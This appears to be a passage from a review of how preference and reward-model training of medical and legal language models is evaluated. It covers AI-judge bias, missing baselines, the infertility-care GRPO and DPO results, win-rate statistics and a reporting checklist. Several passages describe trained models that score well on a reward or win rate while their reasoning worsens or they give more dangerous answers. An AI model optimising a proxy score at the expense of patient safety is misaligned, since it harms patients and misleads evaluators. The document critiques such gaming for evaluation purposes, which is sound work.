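The judge, o3-mini, also labelled the data used to train the reward model. Any bias in its labels passes through the reward model to the answering model, and o3-mini then scores the result as an improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that o3-mini kept 97.3% of its labels when asked to review them, but its earlier verdict was visible each time, so this is weak evidence that the labels were right.

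Their human checks are better evidence. Annotators agreed with about 81% of a sample of o3-mini's labels, and preferred the trained Mistral model in 99 of 150 comparisons (66%). For question answering, they preferred it in 31 of 50 (62%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. The annotators also followed the same criteria as o3-mini, so they may have missed faults that those criteria don't cover.

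The only baseline was each model before training, so it is unclear how much the reward model contributed. A simple control would be to fine-tune another copy of each model on one of the 16 answers, chosen at random. If that copy improved nearly as much, most of the benefit would come from the extra fine-tuning.

If experts can't judge every version, a second automatic judge is a partial safeguard. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rescored its results with another evaluator, and all five measures moved in the same direction. Its tests also show why one overall score isn't enough. On one small model, rewarding the use of evidence raised the evidence score from 0.564 to 0.770 but lowered the diagnostic accuracy score from 0.575 to 0.545.

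### Medical and legal systems from 2025 and 2026

Few reports on recent systems isolate what a preference reward model adds. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese medical model trained with separate reward models for honesty and helpfulness, along with other rewards. The version trained with GRPO scored 3.84 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.49 for DPO and 3.60 for DeepSeek-R1. This compares two ways of using the rewards, but includes neither the model after fine-tuning alone nor a run without the preference rewards. Retrieving knowledge while answering had a clear effect of its own, raising QuarkMed's accuracy on exam questions for senior health professionals from 51.7% to 67.7%.

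*ProMedical* trained its reward model on preferences for one criterion at a time. In training the answering model, a single safety violation outweighed all of an answer's other merits. Accuracy rose by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7% over the starting model, Qwen3-8B, on a test checked by licensed physicians. Those gains result from the whole method, including the detailed criteria and the safety penalty.

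*G3PO* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of preferences, because it compares training on checkable answers alone with training that also uses preferences. The combined method ranked first or tied for first on three of four medical reasoning tests. These tests have definite answers, so they can't show whether preferences improved tone, emphasis or caution.

Results for DPO are mixed. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), it did worse than fine-tuning on one measure of clinical accuracy for two of three models, though the DPO results came from single runs. *MedLLM* (2026) found that DPO made a very small model separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply but hardly changed its accuracy. In *G-CARL* (2026), which explains medical reports to patients, DPO did worst of the reinforcement learning methods tested. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of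 covering the range of possible answers with preference pairs. Its human evaluation is worth copying because both clinicians and patients compared the final system with the base model, the fine-tuned model and a version trained with an AI judge.

The most instructive medical comparison used a reward for accuracy, not a preference reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained a model on records of infertility treatment, then trained it further with GRPO. Average accuracy on three diagnosis and treatment decisions rose only from 76.69% to 77.14%. For 100 cases, doctors chose the best of three answers without knowing their source:

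| Answer | Chosen as best | Contained hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 51.2% | 18.6% |
| Model after GRPO | 26.2% | 15.0% |
| The original physician's plan | 22.7% | – |

The doctors rated the fine-tuned model's reasoning clearer and its plans more feasible, but it made things up more often. GRPO had rewarded only the final decisions, not the quality of the explanation.

Average accuracy changed little, but accuracy also changed more for particular treatments. Judging from the reported percentages, the model after GRPO correctly chose standard sperm injection for about 52 of the 96 patients who had received it, down from 61. For a form of embryo testing, correct choices rose from 7 of 16 patients to 10. The paper reports this as a gain of 20.9 points on a combined measure of accuracy, but the gain is based on three more patients.

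In the same project's DPO version, the share of initial diagnoses that were at least partly correct fell from 87.45% to 41.29%. The preference pairs may be the cause, because they always ranked the recorded decision above the fine-tuned model's answer, even in 300 cases where the model had chosen the right treatment and drug regimen.

Win rates and exam scores can also diverge. *PulseMind* (2026) is a medical model for longer consultations. Reinforcement learning raised its average win rate against six other models from 65.2% to 76.0%, but only marginally improved its results on medical exam questions.

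In law, Franzone and colleagues tested reward models but did not test any answering model trained against them, so their results don't show how much such training would improve the answers.

### Reading a win rate

Suppose pharmacists compare the trained model with the fine-tuned one on 200 questions, and the trained model wins 120 times. Its win rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} = 0.60 \pm 0.068$$

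or about 53% to 67%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the pharmacists' preference is probably real.

This calculation assumes 200 independent comparisons. If four pharmacists each judged the same 50 questions, their verdicts on a question would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 200 verdicts would carry only as much information as 80 independent ones. The interval would then run from 49% to 71%, so the result could be due to chance. The developer should also report ties, because the win rate depends on how they are counted. A result of 100 wins, 60 losses and 40 ties gives 60% if each tie counts as half a win, but 62.5% if ties are left out.

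The win rate contains no information about how many answers were dangerous. Both of these cases fit the same result:

| | Wins for the trained model | Its dangerous answers | The fine-tuned model's dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 120 of 200 | 2 | 20 |
| Case 2 | 120 of 200 | 20 | 2 |

In the second case, the trained model could lose all 20 comparisons in which it gives a dangerous answer and still win the other 120 by being clearer. It would then be the preferred model despite giving ten times as many dangerous answers. The MOOVE data contain a milder real example, in which the most preferred model failed on harmlessness more than twice as often as a close rival.

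Experts have to count dangerous answers separately, and small differences take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of dangerous answers has doubled from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 answers from each model. Most teams can't afford to have experts grade that many, so they should add a separate set of high-risk questions, such as those about drug interactions and emergencies. The failure rate on this set will be higher than in ordinary use, so they should report it separately.

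### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Versions | The base model, documents, instructions and number of sampled answers for each version, and the cost per answer |
| Source of the gain | Results for retrieval, fine-tuning, best of N and reinforcement learning, and for a run without the preference reward |
| Questions | Where they came from, how many of each type, overlap with training data, and any that raters skipped |
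| Raters | Number, qualifications and specialties, and whether any of them supplied training labels |
| Blinding | What raters could see, how the order varied, and how often they could guess which system wrote an answer |
| Main outcome | The measure chosen before anyone saw the results |
| Preferences | Wins, losses and ties, agreement between raters, and a confidence interval that allows for repeated questions or patients |
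| Quality | Accuracy, support from sources, completeness, clarity and length, each by type of question |
| Dangerous answers | The number found and the number checked, for each version and specialty, with high-risk questions separate |
| Declined questions | How many the system declined, and how many of those it would have answered well |
| AI judges | The model, its part in labelling or training, and its agreement with independent experts |
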